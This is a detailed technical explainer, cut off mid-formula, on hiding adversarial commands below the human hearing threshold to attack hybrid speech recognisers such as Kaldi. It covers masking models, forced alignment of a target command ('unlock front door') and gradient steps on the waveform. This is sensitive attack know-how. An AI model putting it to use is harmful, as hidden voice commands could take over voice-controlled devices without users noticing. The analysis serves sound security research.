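# Hiding adversarial commands below the hearing threshold in attacks on hybrid speech recognisers such as Kaldi

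## How a hybrid recogniser works and what an attack on it tries to do

A speech recogniser, such as the one in a voice assistant, turns recorded speech into text. Someone who knows the recogniser's internals can alter a recording so that the recogniser outputs a sentence of that person's choosing, but the alteration tends to add audible noise, such as hiss or crackle. Psychoacoustic hiding makes this noise harder to hear by using a model of human hearing to put it, as far as possible, where the rest of the recording drowns it out. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* and tried it on Kaldi, a free toolkit that researchers use to build recognisers.

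Kaldi, the recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues attacked, is a hybrid. A neural network scores speech sounds frame by frame, and a search through a hidden Markov model turns the scores into words. A hidden Markov model is a chain of states, each covering a short stretch of sound, with a probability on each step from one state to the next.

### From sound to scores

A digital recording of the word "Echo" is a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second. The software cuts this list into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, as Kaldi's *Feature extraction* page explains. A half-second recording yields 48 frames of 400 readings each. A window function fades out the edges of each frame, a Fourier transform computes how much energy the frame holds at each frequency, and a logarithm compresses the result. Kaldi's standard recipe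 then pools the energies into about 23 frequency bands and reduces these to 13 or so numbers. Schönherr and colleagues skipped these last two steps and gave the network the logarithmic spectrum itself.

The network's input is usually a frame together with its neighbours. In the Kaldi system described in *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks*, by Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues, the input spans 11 frames, and the network has six hidden layers of 2,048 units and 8,859 outputs. Each output represents part of a phone (a single speech sound) in a particular context. The usual model, described in Kaldi's *HMM topology and transition modeling*, gives every phone three consecutive states, roughly its start, middle and end. Each state has one transition onward and one back to itself, which lets the model handle different speaking speeds by staying in a state longer for a drawn-out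 vowel.

There are thousands of outputs for only a few dozen phones because the states depend on the phones to either side. A vowel before "k", for example, does not sound quite like the same vowel before "n". With 40 phones there are 64,000 possible sequences of three, far too many to learn separately. The training software therefore groups them using questions about the left, central and right phones, as Kaldi's page on decision trees describes. Several thousand groups normally remain, each with its own number.

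*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists these numbers for "Echo". They come from ASpIRE, a ready-made Kaldi model that is not the one in the hiding study and gives each phone two states instead of three. The opening vowel has 6383 and 5760, the "k" has 6673 and 3787, and the closing vowel has 5316 and 8335. Kaldi decoded the first vowel from one frame of 6383 followed by a run of 5760. Anyone who can make the network produce that pattern can make Kaldi output that vowel, whatever the recording sounds like to a person.

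For each frame the network's scores are positive and add up to one. Schönherr and colleagues call them pseudo-posteriors. They estimate how probable each state is, given the sound. The search needs the reverse, how probable the sound is given the state, and Bayes' rule supplies it, as a University of Edinburgh course exercise explains. In the notation of Veselý and colleagues:

log p(o | s) = log y(s) − log P(s)

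Here o is the sound in the frame, y(s) is the network's score for state s, and P(s) is the share of the training frames that belong to s. The formula omits a term that is the same for every state. Suppose state A scores 0.30 and makes up 3% of the training frames, while state B scores 0.20 and makes up 0.5%. Dividing each score by its share gives 10 for A and 40 for B, so the rarer state gets the higher value even though the network scored it lower.

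### From scores to words

The search runs over one large graph, which Kaldi's documentation writes as HCLG, after its four components. H holds the hidden Markov states, C the dependence of phones on their neighbours, L the lexicon (which phones make up which word) and G the grammar (which words tend to follow which). A path through the graph is a candidate transcription, complete with timing. Its score is, roughly,

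κ · Σ [log y(s) − log P(s)] + log(probability of the path in the graph)

where the sum runs over the frames. The factor κ shrinks the evidence from the sound relative to the evidence from the graph; Kaldi's documentation gives 0.083 as an example value for recognition. A dynamic-programming algorithm finds the best path without listing them all.

A recogniser needs a grammar to distinguish words that sound the same. *Decoding graph construction in Kaldi*, a blog post by vpanayotov (2012), builds a graph from the three words "ache", "Cay" and "K.". The last two have identical phones, so acoustic evidence cannot separate them. The recogniser has to rely on the toy grammar, in which a sentence opens with "K." half the time and with "Cay" a quarter of the time.

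Kaldi keeps the network and the search separate, and its decoder accepts scores from any source. Developers could therefore replace the older statistical models (Gaussian mixtures) with neural networks and keep the rest. They can also add a word to the lexicon without retraining the network. The separation complicates an attack, however. The network is a smooth function, so an attacker can use calculus to find the direction in which to change the input. The search chooses among discrete paths, and many different tables of scores lead to the same sentence. The attacker therefore has to choose one of those tables first, then change the input to bring the network's scores closer to it.

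A fully neural recogniser instead uses a single network to turn audio into text. Its training objective is often connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which sums over the possible timings of a sentence. An attacker can directly optimise the probability of the whole sentence.

### Kaldi in 2026

Kaldi is still available and in use, but the main effort has moved elsewhere. Ecosyste.ms' *kaldi-asr/kaldi* page listed 8,337 commits by 528 authors in July 2025, and Good First Issue's *kaldi-asr/kaldi* listing, which may lag behind the project, dates the last commit to 22 September 2025. Daniel Povey, Kaldi's lead author, had begun work on a replacement in 2019. Leiphone's *兼容PyTorch!语音识别大牛Daniel Povey正式发布新一代框架Kaldi!*, an article from the Chinese trade press, reports Povey's explanation that the old code could no longer keep up with machine learning and that users wanted something lighter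 that worked with PyTorch, the common neural-network library.

Khudanpur, Povey and Żelasko (2021), in *Speech Recognition with Next-Generation Kaldi (K2, Lhotse, Icefall)*, presented k2 as Kaldi's successor and still taught hybrid recipes with it. According to *Next Generation Tools for Spoken Language Science & Technology* (2023), k2 supplies the graph operations, Lhotse prepares the data and Icefall holds the recipes. Icefall's recipes are now mostly fully neural, and the best of these make about two errors per hundred words on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. A few recipes keep a training criterion from the hybrid tradition. Sherpa-onnx, which runs such models on phones and other devices, had reached version 1.12.39 according to pub.dev's *sherpa_onnx 1.12.39* page, and it ranked sixth among trending C++ projects on 21 November 2026 in Star History's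 *k2-fsa/sherpa-onnx* chart.

Hybrid methods are still used where timing matters more than raw accuracy. The Montreal Forced Aligner, which phoneticians use to match recordings to transcripts, models each phone as a short chain of hidden Markov states. Its *Hidden Markov Models* page explains that a phone can last as little as 10 milliseconds, compared with 30 in the standard chain, so that the aligner can handle very short sounds. Kaldi's approach to feature extraction is also still used outside its recogniser. Lhotse's *Feature extraction* page describes its own versions as very close to the original. An attack on a Kaldi hybrid in 2026 therefore targets an older design that remains in use, and only testing can show whether the results apply to newer recognisers.

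### What the attacker wants

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. If x is the original recording and δ is the perturbation, the sound that the attacker adds, then the altered recording is x′ = x + δ. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOMPTEUR* that spoiling a transcription is fairly easy but not much use. They and the 2018 study consider the harder case, in which the attacker picks a target sentence in advance. In the example from *DOMPTEUR*, a recording of "Play the Beatles" is transcribed as "Unlock the front door".

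The 2018 study makes generous assumptions about what the attacker can do. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and there is no time limit on running the model to prepare the file. The recogniser is set up to work as well as it can, and nobody retrains it after the file is prepared. The file then goes straight into the recogniser, with no loudspeaker, room, microphone or compression on the way.

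Full knowledge is the easier of these two assumptions to defend. Eisenhofer and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They add that attackers have built working approximations of secret models by querying them. The perfect channel is harder to defend, because most of the alarming scenarios, such as a radio broadcast that triggers a device in the kitchen, involve sound travelling through air. Schönherr and colleagues left that case for later work.

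This threat model sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. As Eisenhofer and colleagues observe, an attacker with complete control of the input could always replace the recording with one of someone speaking the command. An attack should therefore be judged both on whether the recogniser transcribes the command and on whether a listener would notice the change.

The usual measure of the first half is the word error rate, or WER:

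WER = (D + I + S) / N

D, I and S are the fewest word deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn a reference text into the output, and N is the number of words in the reference. In ordinary use the reference is what the speaker said. Here it is the target sentence, so a lower WER means the output is closer to what the attacker wants. If the target is "open the door" and the recogniser outputs "please play the next song now", only "the" matches. The other words count as two substitutions and three insertions, which makes five errors against three reference words, or a WER of 167%. WERs above 100% occur in the experiments because, when an attack fails, the recogniser often outputs the original speech, which may be much longer than the target.

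### Decibels, and why they do not settle audibility

A decibel expresses a ratio on a logarithmic scale. Ten decibels is a factor of 10 in energy, 20 decibels a factor of 100, and 3 decibels about a factor of two. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so 20 decibels is only a factor of 10 in amplitude. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the original recording with the perturbation:

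SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the original / energy of the perturbation)

A higher value means a weaker perturbation. The best average that Schönherr and colleagues report is 21.76 decibels, so the added sound has about 1/150 of the energy of the original (10^(21.76/10) ≈ 150), or about one twelfth of its amplitude.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) adds up energy regardless of where it falls in time and frequency, so it can't show whether people will hear a perturbation. The same amount of noise could be a hiss in the pause between two words, where anyone would hear it, or be inaudible beneath a loud chord. For this reason, Schönherr and colleagues do not accept SNR as a measure of what people perceive, though they use it to compare their attack with others. Yuan and colleagues convert 14 decibels, the lowest SNR among their directly fed files, into a perturbation of about 4% and conclude that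 it should be too slight to notice, but the figure alone does not support that conclusion.

### Attacks that people could hear, and attacks with ultrasound

The attacks available before 2018 all had drawbacks, according to Schönherr and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, who were both promoting attacks of their own. Vaidya and colleagues altered recordings until their acoustic features matched those of a command, but this left heavy distortion that a listener could easily hear. Carlini and colleagues' "hidden voice commands" were mostly unintelligible to people, but they sounded like bursts of noise and might make an attentive listener suspicious. The white-box version also worked only on older Gaussian-mixture recognisers, not on neural ones. Zhang and colleagues' DolphinAttack carried the command on inaudible ultrasound, above 20 kilohertz, and relied on a flaw in microphones, whose circuits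 convert part of the ultrasound back into the speech band. It needs a special transmitter close to the victim and tuning to the particular microphone, and a better microphone or a filter stops it. At about the same time as the hiding study, Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a fully neural recogniser, by gradient descent on the CTC objective. Their attack could target any sentence, but it took hours per file by Schönherr and colleagues' account, and it limited the perturbation with a rule from image attacks that ignores how hearing works. CommanderSong attacked Kaldi itself by hiding commands in songs, but it had no model of hearing either. There was still no attack on a neural recogniser that used ordinary audible frequencies, needed no special hardware, and placed the added sound according to what the ear can detect.

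## What hearing research says about sounds that mask other sounds

Whether a person hears a faint sound depends on its frequency, on what else is playing and on what has just stopped. Audio engineers rely on this to compress music. An MP3 encoder stores sound coarsely, which adds noise, and it calculates where to put that noise so that it is meant to go unnoticed. An attacker can use the same calculation to place a perturbation. Schönherr and colleagues took their hearing thresholds from MP3 compression, and they trace these thresholds to listening experiments by Zwicker and colleagues.

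### The threshold in quiet

Hearing researchers measure level in decibels of sound pressure relative to a fixed reference, 20 micropascals. Zero is close to the faintest sound people can detect, and 140 is around the threshold of pain. The threshold in quiet is the level at which a listener can just detect a pure tone when nothing else is sounding. Painter and Spanias, in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (2000), a review of compression methods, trace its dependence on frequency to results that Fletcher reported in 1940. Engineers now use a fitted formula, with f in kilohertz:

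T(f) = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · exp(−0.6 · (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴

The threshold of hearing in quiet follows a bowl-shaped curve. It falls from 33 decibels at 62.5 hertz to 3.4 at 1 kilohertz and about −5 near 3.3 kilohertz, then rises to 51 at 15 kilohertz. Moore writes in *Psychoacoustics* that people probably cannot truly hear pure tones below about 20 hertz, though they can sometimes feel very intense low tones as vibration.

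The steep rise in the hearing threshold at high frequencies is of little use to someone attacking a speech recogniser. Audio sampled 16,000 times per second carries nothing above 8 kilohertz, where the threshold in quiet is still only 4.8 decibels. Within the range the recogniser receives, this threshold leaves substantial room to hide sound only at the lowest frequencies, so attackers must rely on masking for the rest.

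### Masking across frequency

Sound entering the inner ear sets up a travelling wave along the basilar membrane, a strip that responds to different frequencies at different places. A strong sound excites the place that responds to its frequency and the region around it, so a weaker sound that would excite the same region has little effect.

Experimenters measured the width of the region by placing a narrow band of noise between two tones and moving the tones apart. The level at which listeners could just hear the noise stayed the same until the gap reached a certain width, then fell quickly. That width is the critical band. Painter and Spanias give it as about 100 hertz for centre frequencies up to 500 hertz and roughly 20% of the centre frequency above that. The Bark scale uses the critical band as its unit, and about 24 Bark cover the main range of hearing. The usual conversion, again with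 f in kilohertz, is

z(f) = 13 · arctan(0.76 · f) + 3.5 · arctan((f / 7.5)²)

which puts 1 kilohertz at 8.5 Bark, 2 kilohertz at 13.1 and 4 kilohertz at 17.3. The scale is convenient because masking curves have similar shapes wherever they fall on it. It is not the only one. Moore and Glasberg's measurements, which Painter and Spanias also describe, imply that the ear's filters go on narrowing below 500 hertz. If so, a calculation in Bark may overstate how far masking spreads among low frequencies.

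Schönherr and colleagues reproduce a standard illustration from Zwicker's work, in which a 60-decibel masker at 1 kilohertz raises the hearing threshold to a peak around its own frequency. Sounds below the peak are inaudible, although most would be easy to hear in a silent room. The caption calls the masker a tone, but its label, L_CB, is the usual symbol for noise one critical band wide. The difference matters because noise is a much better masker than a tone. In the experiments that Painter and Spanias cite, 80 decibels of narrow-band noise at 410 hertz hid a tone of 76 decibels at the same frequency, a margin of 4 decibels. An 80-decibel tone at 1 kilohertz hid noise only up to 56 decibels, a margin of 24. A hissing consonant or a cymbal is therefore much better cover for added noise than a flute holding one note at the same level.

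### Masking across time

Painter and Spanias, citing Zwicker and Fastl, report that masking also persists for 50 to 300 milliseconds after the masking sound stops, depending on that sound's strength and duration. A masker can also hide sounds that come just before it, because the ear takes time to process a sound, but this backward masking is significant for only 1 to 2 milliseconds. In one study, the threshold 2 milliseconds before the masker began was 25 decibels lower than during it. Researchers disagree about how long backward masking can last, and the amount they measure depends heavily on how well trained the listeners are.

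Forward masking is better understood. Jesteadt, Bacon and Lehman (1982) list four studies that varied the delay, and in all four, masking fell linearly with the logarithm of the delay. Masking therefore drops as much between 10 and 20 milliseconds after the masker as it does between 100 and 200. Fastl's *Temporal Masking Effects* (1977) measures forward masking with short tone pulses and bursts of critical-band noise, varying the delay, the test frequency, the masker's level and duration, and the tone's duration. At its start, a masker can hide a short tone up to 10 decibels stronger than it can a moment later.

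An attacker can partly use the gap after a loud vowel to hide sound, but can use only the last millisecond or two before a drum hit.

### From a spectrum to a hearing threshold

Applying these findings to a recording requires a procedure that calculates a hearing threshold for each moment and frequency. A widely used one is in an annex to ISO's *Coding of Moving Pictures and Associated Audio for Digital Storage Media* (1991), the committee draft of the MPEG-1 standard. MPEG-1 has three audio layers, and the third and most complex is MP3. The annex is informative, so encoder makers can use another model. Its Model 1 is written for the two simpler layers but can be adapted to MP3, for which the final standard recommends a different model.

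The calculation begins with a short stretch of sound of 512 or 1,024 samples, which is 11 or 21 milliseconds at 48,000 samples per second. As in Kaldi, a window function and a Fourier transform turn it into the energy at each frequency. The file doesn't record how loud the sound will be in a room, so the model sets the maximum value to 96 decibels of sound pressure as an assumption.

The procedure next selects the maskers. It treats a peak in the spectrum as tonal if the peak is at least 7 decibels above the lines a short distance away on either side, and it includes the energy of the two adjacent lines in the peak's level. It combines the remaining energy in each critical band into a single noise masker. It then discards any masker below the threshold in quiet and keeps only the strongest of any tonal maskers within half a Bark of each other.

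Each remaining masker, with level X at position z on the Bark scale, contributes a threshold of

X + a + v

where a is an offset that depends on the type of masker:

tonal: a = −6.025 − 0.275 · z
noise: a = −2.025 − 0.175 · z

and v is the spreading function, which lowers the threshold with distance. If d is the distance in Bark from the masker to the frequency of interest, negative on the low side, then

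v = 17 · (d + 1) − (0.4 · X + 6), for −3 ≤ d < −1
v = (0.4 · X + 6) · d, for −1 ≤ d < 0
v = −17 · d, for 0 ≤ d < 1
v = −(d − 1) · (17 − 0.15 · X) − 17, for 1 ≤ d < 8

Outside these limits the model ignores the masker. Finally, it combines all the contributions at a given frequency with the threshold in quiet.

Suppose a 60-decibel tone at 1 kilohertz plays alone. Its position is 8.511 Bark, so a = −6.025 − 0.275 · 8.511 = −8.37. At its own frequency, the tone can hide a sound of up to about 51.6 decibels.

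At 1,250 hertz, which is 250 hertz above the masker, the Bark value is 9.974, so d = 1.463. The spreading function gives −0.463 · (17 − 9) − 17 = −20.70, and the masked threshold is 60 − 8.37 − 20.70 = 30.9 decibels. The threshold in quiet at this frequency is 2.5 decibels, too low to affect the result.

At 750 hertz, which is as far below the masker in hertz as 1,250 is above it, the position is 6.770 Bark and d = −1.741. The spreading function gives 17 · (−0.741) − 30 = −42.60, so the masker contributes only 9.0 decibels. The threshold in quiet is 4.5 decibels, close enough to the masker's contribution to affect the result, and the two combine to give a threshold of 10.3 decibels. A sound of 25 decibels would therefore be audible at 750 hertz but inaudible at 1,250. Masking in this model extends much further above the masker's frequency than below it. A noise masker would have contributed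 4.9 decibels more at both frequencies.

The last step, from 9.0 and 4.5 to 10.3, depends on how the contributions combine, and descriptions of the method differ on this. In the ISO draft the rule is a sum of powers:

combined threshold = 10 · log₁₀(10^(T/10) + 10^(M₁/10) + 10^(M₂/10) + …)

where T is the threshold in quiet and each M is one masker's contribution. Painter and Spanias give the same rule in their text, but a caption in their article says to take the maximum of the masked threshold and the threshold in quiet. That would give 9.0 decibels at 750 hertz, not 10.3. The attack study by Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, describes masking as additive "in the logarithmic domain", which taken literally would mean adding decibels. Their formula adds powers, as the draft does. The wording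 is not harmless: two contributions of 30 decibels make 33 if powers add, 30 under the maximum rule and an absurd 60 if decibels add. Of the two sensible rules, the sum of powers always gives the attacker a little more room.

### The versions that attackers used

Schönherr and colleagues calculate hearing thresholds with software that processes the sound in blocks of 576 samples and compares each block with the previous one. The software groups the spectrum into bands related to the Bark scale and computes the energy of each band. The result is a matrix of thresholds over time and frequency, scaled so that the largest bin does not exceed 95 decibels. The attackers then let the perturbation exceed these thresholds by a chosen number of decibels, the tolerance λ.

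Qin and colleagues, who attacked a fully neural recogniser, print their formulas. They use masking across frequency only and set the loudest bin to 96 decibels. Their windows are 2,048 samples long and start 512 samples apart. They treat every masker as tonal, so that the threshold "can always mask out the noise". Their offset for tonal maskers is the same as in the ISO draft, but their spreading function is simpler. It falls by 27 decibels per Bark on both sides of the masker, except that for maskers over 40 decibels, the slope at frequencies above the masker is shallower by 0.37 decibels per Bark for each decibel over 40.

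For the 60-decibel tone, this lowers the threshold to 23.0 decibels at 1,250 hertz and 7.5 at 750, which is stricter than the ISO model. For a 90-decibel tone, the ISO model is the stricter one, giving 63.0 decibels at 1,250 hertz and 27.1 at 750, while the formulas of Qin and colleagues give 69.2 and 34.6. Since Qin and colleagues scale the loudest bin to 96 decibels, maskers near 90 are likely in any loud passage, where their formulas allow a perturbation 6 to 8 decibels stronger than the ISO standard's own example does. "Below the hearing threshold" can therefore mean noticeably different things in two papers that both cite psychoacoustics.

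Both attacks also set the decibel scale by the recording's own peak. Painter and Spanias instead describe setting it by the loudest signal the file format can hold, which they place near 90 decibels. A murmured recording that peaks 30 decibels below that limit would then peak at about 60. Under the attacks' scaling, a murmur and a shout both peak at 95 or 96 decibels, so their difference in loudness does not affect the thresholds.

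### Turning the volume up or down

The listener, or whoever set the volume on the radio, chooses the playback level. Painter and Spanias acknowledge this problem in compression and say the usual solution is to assume that the smallest signal the file can hold plays at about 0 decibels. They call this assumption conservative for quiet to moderate listening.

A volume change raises or lowers the recording and the perturbation together, so it leaves the perturbation's audibility unchanged only where the hearing threshold moves by the same amount. The threshold in quiet depends on the ear and does not move. The table extends the worked example to a case where a perturbation sits exactly on the ISO threshold at four frequencies while the 1-kilohertz tone plays at 60 decibels, and the volume then changes by 20 decibels. It gives the resulting headroom, which is the hearing threshold minus the level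 of the perturbation. A negative value means that the model predicts an audible sound.

| Frequency | Threshold at the assumed volume | Headroom after turning down by 20 dB | Headroom after turning up by 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz (threshold in quiet only) | 11.0 dB | +20.0 dB | −20.0 dB |
| 750 Hz (below the masker) | 10.3 dB | +14.8 dB | −9.2 dB |
| 1,000 Hz (at the masker) | 51.6 dB | 0.0 dB | 0.0 dB |
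| 1,250 Hz (above the masker) | 30.9 dB | −0.6 dB | +1.4 dB |

At 250 hertz, where only the threshold in quiet applies, turning up the volume makes the perturbation easier to hear by the full amount of the increase, and turning it down does the opposite. At the masker's own frequency, changing the volume makes no difference. Between these extremes, the effect depends on how the spread of masking varies with level. Below the masker's frequency, the masking slope steepens as the masker gets louder, so turning up the volume exposes the perturbation. Above it, a louder masker reaches further, so turning up the volume helps hide the perturbation.

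Because of this upward spread, turning the volume down can expose a perturbation as well as hide it, so assuming a high level is not always the safe choice. Assuming 95 or 96 decibels at the peak is strict about the threshold in quiet, because most people will play the file more softly and the faintest parts will become even harder to hear. But it also assumes that loud maskers hide sounds well above them in frequency, which they do less effectively at lower volume. Suppose the attacker assumes a masker is at 90 decibels, but the listener plays it at 60. A perturbation at 2 kilohertz that just met the ISO threshold in the calculation is now 15 decibels above it, or about 13 decibels with the slopes that Qin and colleagues use. This is the worst case, a single tone with nothing else near the perturbation, and real speech or music usually supplies other maskers.

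### Listeners and noises that the model does not describe

The formula for the threshold in quiet represents a young person with acute hearing, listening in silence. An older listener, or anyone in a kitchen with a fan running, will usually hear less than the formula predicts, which helps the attacker. The masking curves, by contrast, describe typical results, so some listeners may be able to pick out a sound under a masker where most people could not. Findings on backward masking suggest that the listener's experience also matters. Painter and Spanias write that encoders rely on "generalized receiver models", where the receiver is the human ear.

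Encoder designers built these procedures to control coding noise, and an attacker who applies the thresholds one frequency bin at a time drops some of their precautions. The ISO model computes a threshold for each frequency but then uses the lowest value in each of 32 subbands, so a threshold peak beside a masker does not set the limit for neighbouring frequencies. At higher bit rates, it also lowers the threshold in quiet by 12 decibels. Qin and colleagues do neither, so their perturbation can follow the threshold curve up to its peaks.

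Treating every masker as tonal does not fully make up for this. The tonal offset at 1 kilohertz is 8.4 decibels, but the experiment with an 80-decibel tone and a band of noise found a margin of 24 decibels. Citing work by Hall, Painter and Spanias also warn that energy-based methods, including the MPEG ones, may hold only when the masker is at least as wide in frequency as the sound it is supposed to hide. A held vowel is a series of narrow peaks, so a perturbation spread across the gaps between them is wider than its maskers.

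Timing is another weak point. Qin and colleagues used speech sampled 16,000 times per second, so their window lasts 128 milliseconds, and everything inside one window counts as simultaneous. If a loud word begins halfway through, its energy raises the threshold for the silence before it, although real backward masking covers only the last millisecond or two of that silence. Overlapping windows reduce this error but do not remove it. Compression engineers call the result pre-echo, a faint noise just before a sharp sound, and many encoders limit it by switching to shorter blocks at such moments.

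## From a target sentence to an altered waveform

Schönherr and colleagues illustrate their method with an 11-second recording of someone reading a sentence about an airline union, which they alter until Kaldi transcribes it as "Deactivate security camera and unlock front door". They first choose which hidden Markov state should get the highest score in each frame and calculate the hearing threshold of the original recording. They then keep the chosen states and the threshold fixed while changing the recording in several hundred small steps. Each step moves the network's scores towards the chosen states, and the threshold determines how much each part of the spectrum may change.

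### Choosing when each sound occurs

The target sentence has about 40 phones, or about 120 states at three per phone, and the recording has about 1,100 frames. Because a state can repeat, the sentence fits the recording in an enormous number of ways. If every state gets at least one frame and there are no pauses, even "Echo", with three phones and nine states, fits into a half-second recording of 48 frames in 314,457,495 ways (the number of ways to place eight boundaries in the 47 gaps between frames). All of these produce the same word, so the attacker can choose any of them.

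Schönherr and colleagues choose the state sequence by forced alignment, which Kaldi's *Glossary of terms* defines as finding the best path of states for a known transcript. Engineers use it in training, when they have a recording and its text but do not know when each sound begins. According to Kaldi's *Decoding-graph creation recipe (training time)*, the software builds the same kind of graph as for recognition, except that the grammar contains only the given sentence. The search therefore determines only the timing and which of the lexicon's alternative pronunciations and optional silences to use. The attacker runs forced alignment on a mismatched pair, the airline recording and the camera sentence, and gets the sentence's best-fitting state sequence, although the fit is poor.

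A small example shows what the program does. Suppose the target consists of state A followed by state B, the recording lasts four frames, and the network gives these scores:

| State | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The scores are low because the recording contains neither sound. Of the three possible timings, the product of the scores is 0.0000002 if A lasts one frame, 0.000002 if it lasts two, and 0.000008 if it lasts three. If we ignore transition probabilities and how common each state is, forced alignment chooses the third. Frame 3 already scores four times higher for A than for B, so it needs less alteration to pass as A.

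The alignment assigns one state to each frame. Kaldi can convert this into a table that gives each frame's assigned state a weight of 1 and every other state 0. Schönherr and colleagues call their table the target pseudo-posteriors. It covers the whole recording, so the attacker has to remove the old sentence as well as insert the new one. For example, frames in which the speaker says "airlines" must now score as part of "unlock", or as silence if the alignment puts a pause there.

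Kaldi sometimes finds no alignment because, to save time, it drops any partial path that falls too far behind the best one. If no path reaches the end, it tries again with a wider margin, 40 instead of 8 in the documentation's example. Alignment may fail both times if the recording sounds nothing like the target. Schönherr and colleagues then divide the recording equally among the states, which in the airline example would give each state about nine frames. Kaldi's *align-equal-compiled.cc File Reference* describes a tool that produces equally spaced alignments to get training started. An equal division ignores what the recording sounds like, so in the small example it would assign frame 3 to B and make the attacker's job harder.

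Schönherr and colleagues also say that forced alignment moves the target into the parts of the recording where people are least likely to notice it. It does this only indirectly, because the alignment program uses the recogniser's scores and not the hearing threshold. It finds the timing that requires the least change to the scores. That often means less added noise, but a frame that needs little change may fall in a pause, where even faint noise is audible. The method also keeps its initial timing even when later changes to the recording have made another timing easier.

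### Why the search needs no gradient

Once the attacker has fixed the state sequence, they can measure progress at the network's output. The attack therefore needs no gradient from Kaldi's search, which would not supply a useful one because it jumps between discrete paths.

The measure of progress is the cross-entropy, which in its standard form is

L = −Σ y′(t, s) · log y(t, s)

where y(t, s) is the network's score for state s in frame t, y′(t, s) is the target value, and the sum runs over all frames and states. If y′ is 1 for the assigned state and 0 for the others, only one term per frame remains:

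L = −Σ log y(t, sₜ)

where sₜ is the state assigned to frame t. In the small example, the forced alignment starts with a loss of 11.7 and the equal division with 13.1. The loss would reach zero if the network gave every assigned state a score of 1.

Schönherr and colleagues print the formula with y and y′ swapped. This must be a mistake, because their version would require the logarithm of zero for every state except the assigned one.

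Such a network usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns arbitrary numbers into positive scores that add up to one. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each of those numbers is y − y′. If the assigned state scores 0.08 and a rival scores 0.30, the derivatives are −0.92 and +0.30. A step against the gradient therefore raises the assigned state's number and lowers the rival's, and the gradient shrinks as the assigned state's score approaches 1.

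A low loss does not guarantee the right transcription, because the grammar also affects the result, but the attack can succeed without perfect scores. Suppose the assigned states score 0.9 in each of 48 frames, the states of a rival sentence score 0.05, and all these states are equally common. With the acoustic scale κ at 0.083, each frame adds 0.083 · ln(0.9 / 0.05) = 0.24 to the target's lead in log score, for a total of 11.5. The recogniser would then choose the rival only if the graph made it about 100,000 times more probable than the target.

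The attacker still has to run the complete recogniser from time to time to check its output. In *IMPERIO*, a later version of the attack for loudspeakers, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) decode after each batch of steps and stop once the output matches the target. They found that every further step added distortion, so stopping early also helps hide the command.

### Carrying the gradient back to the samples

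The network takes a logarithmic spectrum as input, but the attacker has to deliver a sound file. Carlini and colleagues had dealt with this in their "hidden voice commands" by reconstructing sound from features. This is awkward because feature extraction discards information, so many different sounds produce the same features.

Schönherr and colleagues instead treat feature extraction as extra layers at the front of the network, with weights that never change. The recogniser's accuracy stays the same, and the chain rule carries the gradient all the way to the samples:

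∇x = ∂L/∂F(χ) · ∂F(χ)/∂χ · ∂χ/∂x

Here x is the recording, χ the features and F the network. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights while the recordings stay as they are. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the recording:

x ← x − α · ∇x

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Schönherr and colleagues settled on 0.05 after preliminary tests.

The new layers perform four operations, each with a simple derivative. Here, t is the frame, n is the position of a sample within it, k is the frequency bin and N is the number of samples per frame.

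| Operation | Formula | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Window | x_w(t, n) = x(t, n) · w(n) | w(n) |
| Fourier transform | X(t, k) = Σ x_w(t, n) · e^(−i2πkn/N), summed over n | e^(−i2πkn/N) |
| Squared magnitude | \|X\|² = Re(X)² + Im(X)² | 2 · Re(X) and 2 · Im(X) |
| Logarithm | χ = log \|X\|² | 1 / \|X\|² |

The window and the Fourier transform multiply the samples by constants and add them up, so their derivatives are those constants. The Fourier transform produces complex numbers, and the squared magnitude has no single derivative with respect to a complex number. Schönherr and colleagues therefore store the real and imaginary parts separately and differentiate with respect to each.

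If a bin has the value X = 3 + 4i, its squared magnitude is 25, and the derivatives of the squared magnitude with respect to the real and imaginary parts are 6 and 8. Taking the logarithm divides both by 25, which gives 0.24 and 0.32. If the attacker strengthens this component by 10%, to 3.3 + 4.4i, the predicted rise in the feature is 0.24 · 0.3 + 0.32 · 0.4 = 0.20. The actual rise is 0.19.

Multiplying all four derivatives together gives the effect of one sample on one feature:

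∂χ(t, k)/∂x(t, n) = 2 · w(n) · cos(2πkn/N + φ) / |X(t, k)|

where φ is the phase of X(t, k). To change a feature, then, the attack adds or subtracts a short wave at that bin's frequency, in step with the sound already there. Adding it makes the bin louder and subtracting it makes the bin quieter.

Because of the division by |X|, a given change in the samples moves a feature more when its bin is weaker. A bin 40 decibels below another is 100 times as sensitive. If the network depends about equally on all its features, plain gradient descent will therefore make its largest changes where the recording is faintest, such as in pauses and in the gaps between harmonics. These places often have the least masking, which makes the changes harder to hide.

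The same approach works for other kinds of processing, as long as each step has a usable derivative. Kaldi's usual pooling into frequency bands and its final transform are both weighted sums, so an attacker could include them too. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr and colleagues added a room-simulation layer before all the other steps.

The procedure may not reach even a local minimum, although Schönherr and colleagues write that it is guaranteed to. Steps with a constant learning rate can overshoot a minimum or bounce around it, and the scaling described below also alters the gradient. This makes little practical difference, because the attack succeeds with any recording that Kaldi transcribes as the target.

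### Adding the hearing threshold

So far nothing in the procedure limits audible noise. Schönherr and colleagues add the limit by scaling the gradient separately in each time-frequency bin. They first compute the level of the perturbation:

D(t, k) = 20 · log₁₀(|S(t, k) − M(t, k)| / max |S|)

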